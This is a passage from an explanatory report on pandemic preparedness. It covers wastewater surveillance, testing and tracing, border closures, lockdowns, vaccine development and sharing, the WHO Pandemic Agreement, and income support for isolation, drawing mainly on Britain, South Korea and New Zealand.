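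The range makes the cost equally uncertain. A buyer commenting on *Predicting Virus Relative Abundance in Wastewater* paid $13,000 for 10 billion fragments. Suppose a programme sequences every week and needs 100 fragments of a new virus to raise the alarm. At that price, raising it by the time 1% of people have been infected would require spending about $540 a week on sequencing at the best sensitivity and about $340,000 at the worst. Catching the virus at 0.01%, early enough to have some hope of containing it, would cost a hundred times as much. These figures exclude staff and sample preparation, and small orders cost more per fragment.

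Laboratories can save money by using matching strands of genetic material to capture target viruses before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues estimate that this cuts the yearly cost of detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% by a factor of 24 to 29. However, the panel they studied covers only about 40 respiratory viruses, and using it may make an unfamiliar pathogen harder to find, which is a serious drawback for defending against catastrophic risk.

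In 2026 sewage testing for known viruses is routine in many countries, but sequencing for unknown ones is still mostly being piloted. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to build such an early-warning system, has become SecureBio Detection, according to SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*. Funding is unsteady in the United States, where an earlier administration proposed $5.3 billion for early warning over 7 to 10 years, but the 2026 budget request proposed cutting most of the money for the national wastewater programme. Experts in Euronews' *Europe is not ready for the next pandemic, experts warn* (2026) say early detection is still a major weakness in the European Union too.

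### Testing and tracing in South Korea and Britain

South Korea built its system after mishandling an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus that kills about a third of known patients. In May 2015 a traveller brought the virus back from the Middle East. He visited several clinics and hospitals before one diagnosed him, and the government at first refused to name the hospitals where it was spreading. The virus infected 186 people and killed 38.

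South Korea's parliament then gave health officials the power to obtain infected people's phone locations and card payments, and required them to publish where patients had been. Another reform let regulators approve tests provisionally in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known COVID-19 cases, officials asked manufacturers to develop tests, and regulators approved the first on 4 February. By mid-March South Korea had tested more than 250,000 people, compared with about 40,000 in Britain. By the end of the year South Korea had about 900 deaths from COVID-19, while Britain, with 30% more people, had more than 70,000.

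Testing and tracing don't explain all of South Korea's success, since people also wore masks early and the government closed schools. The system also intruded on patients' privacy. When an outbreak began in Seoul's nightclubs in May 2020, publishing patients' movements exposed gay men to harassment. In early 2022 the far more transmissible Omicron variant overwhelmed the tracers, though by then most people had been vaccinated.

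The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) covers the systems Britain had when the pandemic began and those it built later. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry's chair, Hallett, found that Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but too little coordinated laboratory capacity to use it at scale, and had halted widespread community testing by March. Officials then had little idea how fast the virus was spreading. England's later test-and-trace programme had a two-year budget of £37 billion, but in 2021 a parliamentary committee found no clear evidence of how much it had reduced infections.

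Contact tracing is easy to do badly because losses at each step multiply. If tests find half of infected people, tracers reach 70% of their contacts, and 60% of those stay at home in time, then only 21% of all infected people's contacts stay at home in time (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6). More call-centre staff would improve only the second figure. Hallett also criticised weak financial and practical support for people told to isolate, and the programme's former head thinks more money would have saved lives, as BBC News' *Cash to isolate 'would have cut Covid deaths'* reports.

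Hallett made nine recommendations, including one UK-wide system, local support plans, border measures and better data. De Souza (2026) writes in *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7* that directors of public health, who run prevention in local areas, welcome a single system but want defined local roles and data down to postcode level. Their request is sensible because, although laboratories benefit from central planning, finding a reluctant contact often takes somebody who knows the area, as Veneto's local teams did.

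Wales introduced routine testing of care-home residents and staff without symptoms only on 16 May 2020, the last UK nation to do so. Its government blamed a lack of scientific evidence. Bereaved families in Wales were angry about the Inquiry's report. They told McNicholls Vale (2026), in *Covid group receive “most disappointing report to date”*, that it instead points to a lack of resources and preparation, but holds nobody accountable and makes no recommendations specifically for Wales.

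### Closing the border

Two neighbouring territories in the South Pacific provide stark evidence for border closure. On 7 November 1918 the steamer *Talune* arrived in Western Samoa from Auckland with influenza on board. New Zealand's military administration let the passengers land, and about 8,500 people died, more than a fifth of the population. In American Samoa, the naval governor, John Poyer, heard radio reports of the epidemic and imposed a strict quarantine, and islanders patrolled the coast to turn boats away. Nobody there is known to have died of the disease.

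American Samoa had only about 8,000 people, few ships and one main harbour. It also had warning and local leaders who supported the quarantine. But the gap in deaths is too large for any plausible difference between the islands to explain much of it.

New Zealand did the same on a larger scale. It closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020, locked down six days later, and from April required arrivals to spend two weeks in supervised quarantine. By June it had no known active cases. It stopped trying to eliminate the virus in October 2021, after the Delta variant got in, but kept infections fairly low until about nine in ten people over 12 had two vaccine doses. Only 26 people had died of COVID-19 before the Delta outbreak. Over the whole pandemic, excess mortality was close to zero.

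Closure worked because New Zealand shut the border early, eliminated the virus within the country, quarantined nearly everyone who arrived, and had a vaccine to wait for. But foreign tourism, which had brought in about a fifth of export earnings, almost disappeared. Thousands of citizens abroad had to enter a lottery for quarantine rooms, and a court later found that the system had unjustifiably restricted some people's right to come home.

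In a connected country, a partial border closure mostly just delays an outbreak briefly. If infections abroad double every 3.5 days, a country that cuts arrivals by 90% reaches any given number of imported cases about 12 days later (3.5 × log₂ 10), and one that cuts them by 99% reaches it about 23 days later. Once the virus is spreading inside the country, further imports hardly matter. Britain's first wave of Covid-19 began with more than 1,000 separate introductions, mostly from Spain, France and Italy, so a ban on flights from China would have achieved little.

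Britain depends on lorry drivers who cross the Channel with food and medicines. Border closures can also discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. When southern African scientists promptly announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from the region within days, although the variant had already spread elsewhere.

### The dispute over lockdowns

A lockdown is a set of legal orders that close businesses and schools and tell people to stay at home. People arguing about lockdowns often confuse the effect of people meeting less with the effect of the law making them do so.

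The timing of Britain's first lockdown is disputed. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions said that locking down on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave, a 48% reduction. The simple calculation for a 3.5-day doubling time gives a larger reduction, of three-quarters. The Inquiry also concluded that with earlier restrictions the lockdown "might have been shorter or not necessary at all", as quoted in NDTV's *UK's Covid lockdown delay led to 23,000 excess deaths*.

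Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Office for Statistics Regulation partly agreed. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticised the summary for saying that modelling had "established" the figure. It also confirmed with the modeller, Neil Ferguson, that his calculation had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The figure of 23,000 lives therefore measures the effect of the whole package, and can't show how much of it required compulsion. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry conceded that "established" was too definitive, but stood by its conclusion that the lockdown came a week too late.

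Estimates of the effect of lockdowns differ enormously, partly because researchers compare them with different things. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues estimated in 2020 that restrictions had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May. They assumed that without restrictions nobody would have become more careful, which is unlikely once hospitals are filling. The economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke pooled studies comparing stricter and looser rules, and concluded that lockdowns in spring 2020 reduced deaths by 0.2%, which they later revised to about 3%. They excluded epidemic models and studies of acting early, so their figure is weak evidence about the benefit of speed.

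Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) estimated the effects of individual measures in 41 countries. Closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing businesses with close contact each reduced R by a large amount. Adding a stay-at-home order reduced it by only about 13% more, though that would still bring an R of 1.1 down to 0.96 and turn growth into decline. The estimates for individual measures are uncertain because many governments introduced several within days of each other.

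Sweden relied mostly on advice and kept schools open for younger children. By the end of 2020 it had roughly ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Norway, but its excess mortality from 2020 to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe. Sweden's own commission judged in 2022 that relying on advice had been broadly right, but that the government should have acted earlier and more firmly.

The harms caused by lockdowns are also hard to separate from those caused by the pandemic itself. Britain's output fell by about a fifth in the second quarter of 2020, but frightened customers would have stayed away from shops and restaurants even without a lockdown. In the United States, Goolsbee and Syverson found that visits to businesses fell by 60%, and that legal orders explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. This weakens both the case for such orders and the claim that they wrecked the economy.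 The harm from school closures is easier to attribute to governments. Betthäuser and colleagues reviewed 42 studies in 2023 and found that pupils had lost about a third of a year's learning, with larger losses among poorer children. In India, a national lockdown announced with four hours' notice left millions of migrant workers without wages or transport home.

Large, early cuts in contact between people very probably saved many lives in 2020. The extra benefit of stay-at-home orders is much less certain. Long school closures look hard to justify for a disease that rarely killed children, though they could be justified for one that killed many.

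The value of any delay also depends on what becomes available in the meantime. In June 2020 a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients by about a third. Patients infected that autumn could receive it routinely, unlike most of those who fell ill in March.

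## Making and sharing vaccines and drugs

In 2020 most countries were slowing the virus partly to gain time for a vaccine. Margaret Keenan, in Britain, received the first dose outside a trial on 8 December, 332 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Kellam's *Pandemic preparedness* gives the wait as 362 days, which would mean counting from mid-December 2019, when the first known patients were falling ill. New vaccines usually take 10 to 20 years to develop, according to Hallett in *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, published in April 2026 with the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on vaccines and treatments.

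### Where the time went

Keenan's vaccine came from the American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. It uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a genetic instruction that the body's cells follow to make one protein of the virus, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Designers need only the virus's genetic sequence, so they don't have to grow the virus. Moderna, an American company with a similar vaccine, settled its design within two days of the genome's publication.

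| Stage of the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design, animal tests and first batches | 11 January to 23 April | 103 |
| Small trials to choose a version and a dose | 23 April to 27 July | 95 |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 27 July to 9 November | 105 |
| More safety data and the British regulator's decision | 9 November to 2 December | 23 |
| Delivery to the first patient | 2 to 8 December | 6 |

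Trials in people took 200 of the 332 days. In the large trial, researchers gave about 43,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, half to each group, and waited for people to fall ill. In the final count, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had COVID-19, so the vaccine prevented 95% of illness (1 − 8 ÷ 162).

The length of such a trial depends on how common the disease is. If 1 in 1,000 people falls ill each week, a placebo group of 20,000 will have 160 cases in eight weeks. If restrictions cut infections by three-quarters, reaching 160 cases takes 32 weeks. Companies can avoid some of this delay by recruiting in several countries, as Pfizer did.

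Developers saved years by overlapping stages they normally complete one after another. Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined data as they arrived. Hallett also credits decades of earlier mRNA research, much of it on cancer vaccines, and Britain's temporary Vaccine Taskforce, which brought together experts from government and industry.

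Making enough doses took much longer than making the first ones. Vaccinating 8 billion people twice takes 16 billion doses, or 16 months' output at a billion doses a month. Vaccinating only the fifth at highest risk takes just over three months at the same rate, so the order of vaccination matters a great deal. Britain had no factory for mRNA vaccines before the pandemic, as the official Alexandra Jones confirmed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Britain imported many of the about 132 million doses it gave in 2021.

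### Estimates of lives saved

The most cited estimate of the deaths prevented by COVID-19 vaccines comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They fitted a transmission model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, to estimate how fast the virus was spreading at each point. They then ran the model without vaccines and counted the additional deaths.

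COVID-19 vaccines prevented an estimated 14.4 million deaths by 8 December 2021, according to a model based on officially reported deaths. The estimate based on excess mortality was 19.8 million, or 63% of the deaths the model produced without vaccines. About four-fifths of the benefit came from protecting vaccinated people directly, and the rest came from reduced spread and less crowded hospitals.

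These figures are probably too high because the model's scenario without vaccines uses the levels of contact between people that actually occurred. Many governments lifted restrictions in 2021 because people had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, governments and the public would probably have been more cautious. Watson and colleagues did not adjust for this because they had no good way to predict it.

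In *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) gave a far lower estimate of 2.5 million deaths prevented over almost four years (range 1.4 to 4.0 million). Medical Dialogues reports that this is one death prevented for every 5,400 doses, and most of the benefit went to older people. The researchers estimated how many people died and whether they had been vaccinated before infection, then compared this with the deaths expected without vaccines. Ioannidis dismissed the earliest estimates as "2021 speculations" in an interview quoted in EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*.

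The lower figure has problems too. Hallett cites a study that found vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. England has about 0.7% of the world's people, so it is unlikely to account for 18% of 2.5 million lives saved worldwide, even with an older population and high vaccination rates. Either the English figure is much too high or the global one is too low. The true global number is probably well above 2.5 million and below 19.8 million, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

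### The RECOVERY trial

Drugs can help before a vaccine exists, if doctors can find out which ones work. In spring 2020, doctors around the world gave patients dozens of unproven treatments. Many trials were too small to detect a realistic benefit. An analysis by officials at the US drug regulator found that only about 5% of the treatment groups in COVID-19 trials were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer.

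RECOVERY, the British trial that tested dexamethasone, had a very simple design. Its organisers at Oxford University enrolled the first patient nine days after drafting the protocol. Hospital staff filled in a short online form, a computer assigned the patient at random to usual care or usual care plus a drug, and NHS records supplied much of the follow-up data. Researchers could drop a failed drug and add a new one without setting up another trial.

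By June, about 175 hospitals had enrolled more than 11,000 patients. The effect of dexamethasone depended on how ill people were:

| Patients' condition at the start | Died within 28 days, usual care | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| On oxygen only | 26.2% | 23.3% |
| Neither | 14.0% | 17.8% |

Among ventilated patients, dexamethasone saved about one life for every eight people treated. Patients who did not need oxygen seemed to do slightly worse with it, though that difference could be due to chance. Without randomisation, doctors would have had trouble seeing either effect, because they tend to give steroids to the sickest patients. The RECOVERY trial also found that hydroxychloroquine, which many hospitals were using, didn't reduce deaths.

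Hallett cites an estimate that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and 1 million worldwide by March 2021. The worldwide number is very rough, since nobody counted how many patients received the drug. The trial of the drug was new, but it relied on research nurses whom the NHS already employed and on an existing national network for running trials. Countries without such a network can struggle to enrol patients even with an equally good protocol.

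### A vaccine within 100 days

In 2021 Britain used its presidency of the G7, a group of rich democracies, to launch the 100 Days Mission. The mission aims to have a safe and effective vaccine ready for initial use within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, leads much of the work.

A 100-day target counted from the genome's publication would have fallen on 20 April 2020. By then, the world had reported about 170,000 COVID-19 deaths, compared with about 1.5 million by the day of Keenan's injection. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting the target would have prevented a further 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. They estimated that more factories and better delivery in poorer countries would have raised that number to about 11 million.

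Their model assumes that the early vaccine would have worked as well as the real ones, and that factories could have supplied it soon after authorisation. Both assumptions are optimistic. If the first 100 days yield only a few million doses, those can protect health workers but will hardly slow a global epidemic. The model also relies on guesses about how people and governments would have behaved if they had expected a vaccine soon, and the estimates of lives saved rely on similar guesses.

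The more basic difficulty is the length of trials, since Pfizer's large trial alone took 105 days to produce a result. A vaccine can meet the target only if regulators authorise it without such a trial, relying on a small study of immune responses and on earlier trials of a closely related vaccine. This approach works best when scientists already know which immune response protects people.

It also means accepting less evidence on safety. A trial that vaccinates 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000 (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). It would probably miss one that affects 1 in 50,000. This risk is clearly worth taking for a disease that kills a third of those infected. If the disease rarely kills healthy young adults, a government could reasonably vaccinate older people first and wait for more data.

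### Work done before the outbreak

Vaccine designers had an unusual head start on COVID-19. After SARS and MERS, researchers knew which coronavirus protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape, and Oxford University had already tested a MERS vaccine in people. Supporters of the 100 Days Mission want the same head start against each of the roughly two dozen virus families that infect humans. They would develop a prototype vaccine for at least one member of each family and test it in people, then swap in the new virus's genetic sequence when an outbreak begins.

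A prototype vaccine does not always protect against close relatives of the virus it targets. The licensed Ebola vaccine used in outbreaks targets the Zaire species, and no licensed vaccine protects against the Bundibugyo species. Kellam argues that 20,000 doses of an antibody against Bundibugyo could have been available if developers had acted after the West African epidemic. He works for a company that makes antibodies, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but his reasoning is sound. Laboratory-made antibodies protect people immediately and for about six months, which could keep health workers on the job until a vaccine arrives. But they are expensive, and a mutation can make them useless, as happened with several COVID-19 antibodies.

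Governments can insure against a vaccine failing by buying several candidates in advance. If each candidate has a 40% chance of success, five give a 92% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.6⁵). The real chance is lower when all five share a weakness, and most of the leading COVID-19 vaccines used the same viral protein. Governments therefore get more protection from buying different kinds of vaccine. Some of the money will go to vaccines that fail, and auditors and newspapers may later call that spending wasteful.

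Factories also need to keep producing between pandemics, because idle equipment ages and trained staff leave. Britain has a ten-year agreement with Moderna, whose plant near Oxford makes vaccines for seasonal diseases and can switch to a pandemic vaccine. How often such capacity would pay for itself depends on the odds of a severe pandemic.

### Funding and readiness in 2026

The United States was the largest funder of COVID-19 vaccine development, but it has since withdrawn much of its support for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 its health department cancelled an award to Moderna for a pandemic influenza vaccine. In August it announced it would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper airway infections, and that the money would go to vaccines that remain more effective as viruses mutate,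 including some made from whole viruses.

Kennedy is partly right, since protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months and whole-virus vaccines may give broader immunity. But protection against severe disease lasted much longer, and mRNA's main advantage in a pandemic is speed, because manufacturers don't need to grow a dangerous virus first. Cutting these projects before an equally fast replacement exists makes the 100-day target harder to meet. Companies and other funders have continued some of the work. In December 2025, CEPI agreed to support a late-stage trial of Moderna's influenza vaccine, but with much less money than the cancelled award would have provided.

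Britain is spending more on pandemic preparedness, and in its £1 billion strategy of March 2026 the government promises better access to vaccines and treatments, according to Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy*. One of Hallett's five recommendations is a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines and drugs. The other four concern regulators' access to patient data, plans to raise vaccination rates in groups where they were low, better monitoring of those efforts, and a more generous scheme for people injured by vaccines. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026), published on 16 October, sets out what ministers have done about all five.

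### Who got the vaccines

According to Watson and colleagues, 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021, compared with under 4% in low-income countries. Using a model fitted to excess mortality, they estimate that vaccines prevented 66 deaths per 10,000 people in high-income countries and fewer than 3 in low-income countries, whose younger populations explain only part of the gap. If every low-income country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021, vaccines would have saved more than twice as many lives there.

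COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, was meant to prevent this. Its target was lower, at 20% of people in the poorer countries it supplied, and many of those countries missed even that. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and some manufacturers did not deliver what they had promised COVAX. India, where COVAX's largest supplier was based, halted exports for months in 2021 to deal with its own epidemic. Some doses arrived so close to expiry that clinics had little time to use them.

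Some people also missed out in countries that had vaccines. In Indonesia, people without a national identity number couldn't get vaccinated, according to a 20-country research project described by Cullinan (2026) in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 to avoid a repeat of this. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it will bind only countries that ratify it, and none can do so yet. It will open for signature once governments adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, and it will take effect after 60 ratifications.

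Countries that join the agreement will have to strengthen surveillance and their health workforces, attach access conditions to some publicly funded research, and promote the transfer of technology to manufacturers in poorer countries on mutually agreed terms. Many of these duties are loosely worded, and the agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination. The most concrete commitment is that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produce them, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices. A fifth of the roughly 11 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses made in 2021 would have been about 2.2 billion, whereas COVAX did not ship its billionth dose until January 2022.

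The annex would set up the pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) system behind this promise. A laboratory that found a dangerous new virus would share samples through a network coordinated by WHO and put the genetic sequence in a recognised database. Each sample would have a permanent identifier linked to its sequence, so that others could trace both. Companies would accept legally binding terms in return for access, and would owe doses or money if they made products.

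*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival versions of the annex. The Africa Group wants the countries that supply pathogens to keep control of the samples and raw data, and to give access through national and regional institutions. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several ways to gain access.

The hardest dispute is about when companies become bound. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, mostly developing ones, proposed standard contracts that would apply from the moment of access. Their distrust goes back to at least 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members later agreed on a system for influenza that includes contracts with manufacturers.

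The EU and other industrialised countries reply that full obligations from the first stage of research would burden small companies, slow science, and encourage users to get their data elsewhere. Vaccine design began within hours of the open publication of the COVID-19 genome, which supports their concern about speed, but registering and accepting terms online need not take long. The stronger objection is that companies could avoid the system altogether if one copy of a sequence were on an open website.

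Developing countries have good reason to want contracts signed before a pandemic, because they will have little bargaining power once one starts. But COVAX had contracts, and they did not stop late deliveries or export bans. Contracts would protect developing countries better if manufacturers also had factories in more regions, so that no single government could block most of the supply.

Governments missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. They also widened the negotiators' task to include the contracts. Nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the September round called for binding contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat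 Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*), writing for an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, found the mood calmer. Negotiators were still discussing basic matters, including which pathogens the system should cover.

The November round ended without an annex, and governments again committed to finishing it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. The United States left WHO in January 2026 and is outside the talks. American companies could still sign contracts, but the agreement would not require the US government to let the doses leave the country.

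### When vaccines and drugs come too late

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would arrive after the worst of a fast epidemic. If a country of 60 million people has 1,000 infections and the number doubles every 3.5 days, everyone would be infected in about 55 days at that rate. Growth would slow as fewer people remained to infect, but most infections would still come before day 100. If restrictions lengthened the doubling time to two weeks, the same country would have about 140,000 infections on day 100, and a vaccine could still protect nearly everyone. People also need time to become immune, since the Pfizer vaccine required two doses three weeks apart and full protection took at least another week.

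For some diseases, a vaccine may not come for decades. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s, and there is still no vaccine, because the virus mutates quickly and persists inside immune cells. Effective drug combinations were not available until 1996. Someone designing a pathogen as a weapon might choose one that existing vaccines and drugs don't stop.

A very deadly pandemic could also disrupt vaccine making. Trials need nurses, factories need technicians and imported materials, and frozen doses need electricity and drivers. Dexamethasone is cheap and easy to store, but it saved the most lives among patients on ventilators, so it would help far less where hospitals had stopped working. Until a vaccine arrived, the people making it would have to rely on protection that works against an unfamiliar germ, such as respirators and clean air.

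## Public trust, income support and government decisions

Respirators, tests and vaccines protect only if people use them. For a public health plan to work, people have to believe the advice, be able to afford to follow it, and receive it in time, which requires the government to have decided what to advise. Two countries with the same plan can get very different results if they differ in these conditions.

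Modest differences in behaviour can decide whether an epidemic grows. Suppose each infected person would infect 1.4 others (R = 1.4), everyone infected gets tested, and half of transmission happens after the positive result. If half of them stay at home after testing positive, R falls to 1.05 and the epidemic keeps growing. If 70% stay at home, R falls to 0.91 and it shrinks.

### People who could not follow the advice

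In September 2026 the PRIME Commission, a group of experts brought together by the National University of Singapore and the medical journal *The Lancet*, published case studies of 20 countries during COVID-19. According to Navarra Camerucci (2026), in *Megainvestigación*, the work took three years and used both statistics and qualitative research. The Commission's central argument is that "systems create vulnerability", in the words of its co-chair Helena Legido-Quigley, and that people are not vulnerable in themselves.

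Cullinan reports that people in crowded flats had nowhere to isolate, and that in countries including Ethiopia, Mozambique and Lebanon, restrictions on movement cut off the daily earnings of millions. Some households went hungry within days. Peru's emergency cash payments left out domestic workers, and people without identity papers often couldn't claim such payments. Some residents couldn't understand health advice because it wasn't in their language, and older people in Japan struggled with digital information systems. In the United States, fear of immigration enforcement kept some workers away from basic care.

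The slogan is slightly overstated, since COVID-19 was much deadlier for older people everywhere, for biological reasons. A person's risk of dying is the chance of infection multiplied by the chance that the infection kills, and housing and work mostly affect the chance of infection. In British care homes both chances were high, because residents were old and ill and lived close together, and staff often worked in several homes. In March 2020 all four UK governments moved patients out of hospital, some into care homes, without requiring a test. By February 2022, 35,206 care-home residents in England and Wales had died with COVID-19, about a fifth of all such deaths there, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core decision-making and political governance* (2025). An official analysis later traced only 1.6% of English care-home outbreaks to hospital discharges, although limited testing makes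 that figure uncertain. Staff and visitors probably brought in much more of the infection.

Case studies can show how a rule excluded people, but not how many deaths followed. They are also weak evidence for why some countries did better than others. According to the Commission, New Zealand, South Korea, Finland and Bhutan fared better because they had universal health coverage, social protection and trusted institutions. But New Zealand also closed its border and South Korea tested early, while Britain had universal health coverage and a high death toll. With 20 countries and dozens of possible explanations, it is easy to find one that fits by chance.

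The Commission proposes a "whole-of-society" approach to readiness, according to Simon Fraser University's *International commission proposes whole-of-society approach to pandemic readiness* (2026). The UK Inquiry has made a similar but more specific proposal. It wants each UK government to identify in advance who would be most at risk from a disease and who would suffer most from the measures against it, and to set out steps to protect both groups. Officials could start by checking whom each payment scheme and vaccination register would leave out.

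### Poverty, trust and deaths in American states

American states are easier to compare than countries because they share a national government and a vaccine supply. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023) compared COVID-19 deaths in all 50 states and Washington, DC, from January 2020 to July 2022. The study allowed for unreported deaths, then estimated what each state's death rate would have been if its people had been as old and as healthy as the national average. Its measure of health combined seven conditions and risks, including diabetes, heart disease and smoking. After these adjustments, Hawaii had 147 deaths per 100,000 people and Arizona had 581.

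For each measure, the table shows the difference in death rate between an average state and one that was a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher.

| State characteristic | Size of the difference | Death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate | 2.6 percentage points | 23% higher |
| Access to good health care | 3.3 points on an index | 19% lower |
| People without health insurance | 3 percentage points | 17% higher |
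| Education | 0.3 years | 14% lower |
| People who say they trust others | 10 percentage points | 13% lower |
| Income inequality | 0.02 on the Gini scale of 0 to 1 | 12% higher |

If trust caused the whole 13% difference associated with it, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of trusting people would have prevented about 160,000 American deaths. But Bollyky and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, and poor states also tend to have less education, worse health care and less trust. Adding the percentages together would therefore count the same disadvantage several times. The researchers advise considering these characteristics together.

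Adjusting for age and illness greatly changes some states' death rates. Utah's more than doubles, from 219 to 467 per 100,000, because its people are young and healthy, while West Virginia's falls from 575 to 322. Poverty contributes to diabetes and smoking, so adjusting for illness may hide some of poverty's harm. The links in the table persisted when the researchers left out the adjustments for age or illness, which makes the general pattern more believable than any state's exact rank.

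States with more public health staff and spending per head did not have fewer deaths. Poor national data and slow reporting affected every state, and a comparison between states can't detect a weakness they all share, so this result doesn't show that public health departments are useless. Another result suggests that capacity helps only when people are willing to use it. States with more doctors and fewer uninsured people had higher vaccination rates, but only among states that voted Democratic in 2020.

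### Paying people to stay at home

Poverty seems to affect compliance with restrictions more as time goes on. *Heterogeneity in the Effectiveness of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions During the First SARS-CoV2 Wave*, a study of US counties, found that poverty was not linked to the change in compliance over the first 15 days of a restriction, but after 30 days it was the most important factor in low compliance. This is consistent with people running out of savings.

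Britain's statutory sick pay in 2020 was £95.85 a week, less than a fifth of average earnings. In September that year England added a £500 payment for people on low incomes who had to isolate, but the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimated that only about one worker in eight qualified. In surveys from March 2020 to January 2021, about 43% of people with symptoms said they had isolated fully, compared with more than 80% in official surveys of people who had tested positive. The difference may be partly because people find a positive test more convincing than symptoms alone, and partly because those who expect to lose wages may avoid getting tested.

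The evidence that money changes behaviour varies in strength, and the weakest kind is what people say they would do. For *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance with self-isolation*, Bodas and Peleg (2020) surveyed Israeli adults in February and March 2020. In a related article on the February survey, they reported that 94% said they would comply with quarantine if the state replaced their lost wages, and fewer than 57% if it didn't. Actual behaviour may differ a good deal from either figure.

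Comparisons between workplaces provide somewhat better evidence. In a 2020 survey of more than 5,000 English care homes, the odds of infection among residents were 7 to 18% lower in homes that gave staff sick pay. Those homes may also have been better run in other ways.

The best evidence on paid sick leave comes from a US law that gave many workers up to two weeks of it from April 2020. The law made less difference in states that already required employers to offer leave. Pichler, Wen and Ziebarth compared those states with the others before and after the law took effect. They found about 400 fewer confirmed cases per state per day than expected where workers gained new rights. Bollyky and colleagues also found fewer infections in states that funded paid leave, but no clear difference in deaths.

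Whether people self-isolate depends on more than money. *Decision to self-isolate during the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK*, a review, found that people also weighed practical arrangements, trust, the clarity of the guidance and whether isolating seemed worthwhile. *Self-Isolation and Quarantine during the UK's First Wave of COVID-19* (Eraso and Hills, 2021), a study of North London residents, linked breaking the rules to not using community support and to seeing little benefit in following them. Someone who needs food delivered or a parent looked after may leave home even on full pay.

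Isolation payments would probably have been good value. Suppose paying people £500 each raises the share who isolate from 50% to 70%. Paying 100 people then costs £50,000, and 20 more of them isolate. If each of those 20 would otherwise have infected one person, that is £2,500 per infection prevented, without counting the further infections each would have led to. Paying 10 million people would cost £5 billion, about a seventh of the budget for England's test-and-trace programme. The 20-point increase is a guess, because there seems to have been no large randomised trial of isolation payments. A government could have run one by varying the amount between towns.

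### How decisions stalled in Britain

The UK Inquiry's second report, known as Module 2, covers decisions by all four UK governments and describes their response as "too little, too late". It runs to about 800 pages and draws on 166 witnesses, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank.

In January and February 2020, Britain made its main decisions in COBR, a committee of ministers and officials that handles terrorist attacks, natural disasters and riots. In such emergencies, members share information and assign each department a job, and the worst is usually over within days. COVID-19 lasted two years, and almost every measure affected several departments. Closing schools, for instance, kept some nurses at home with their children. Ministers needed permanent staff to compare options, estimate side effects and plan weeks ahead.

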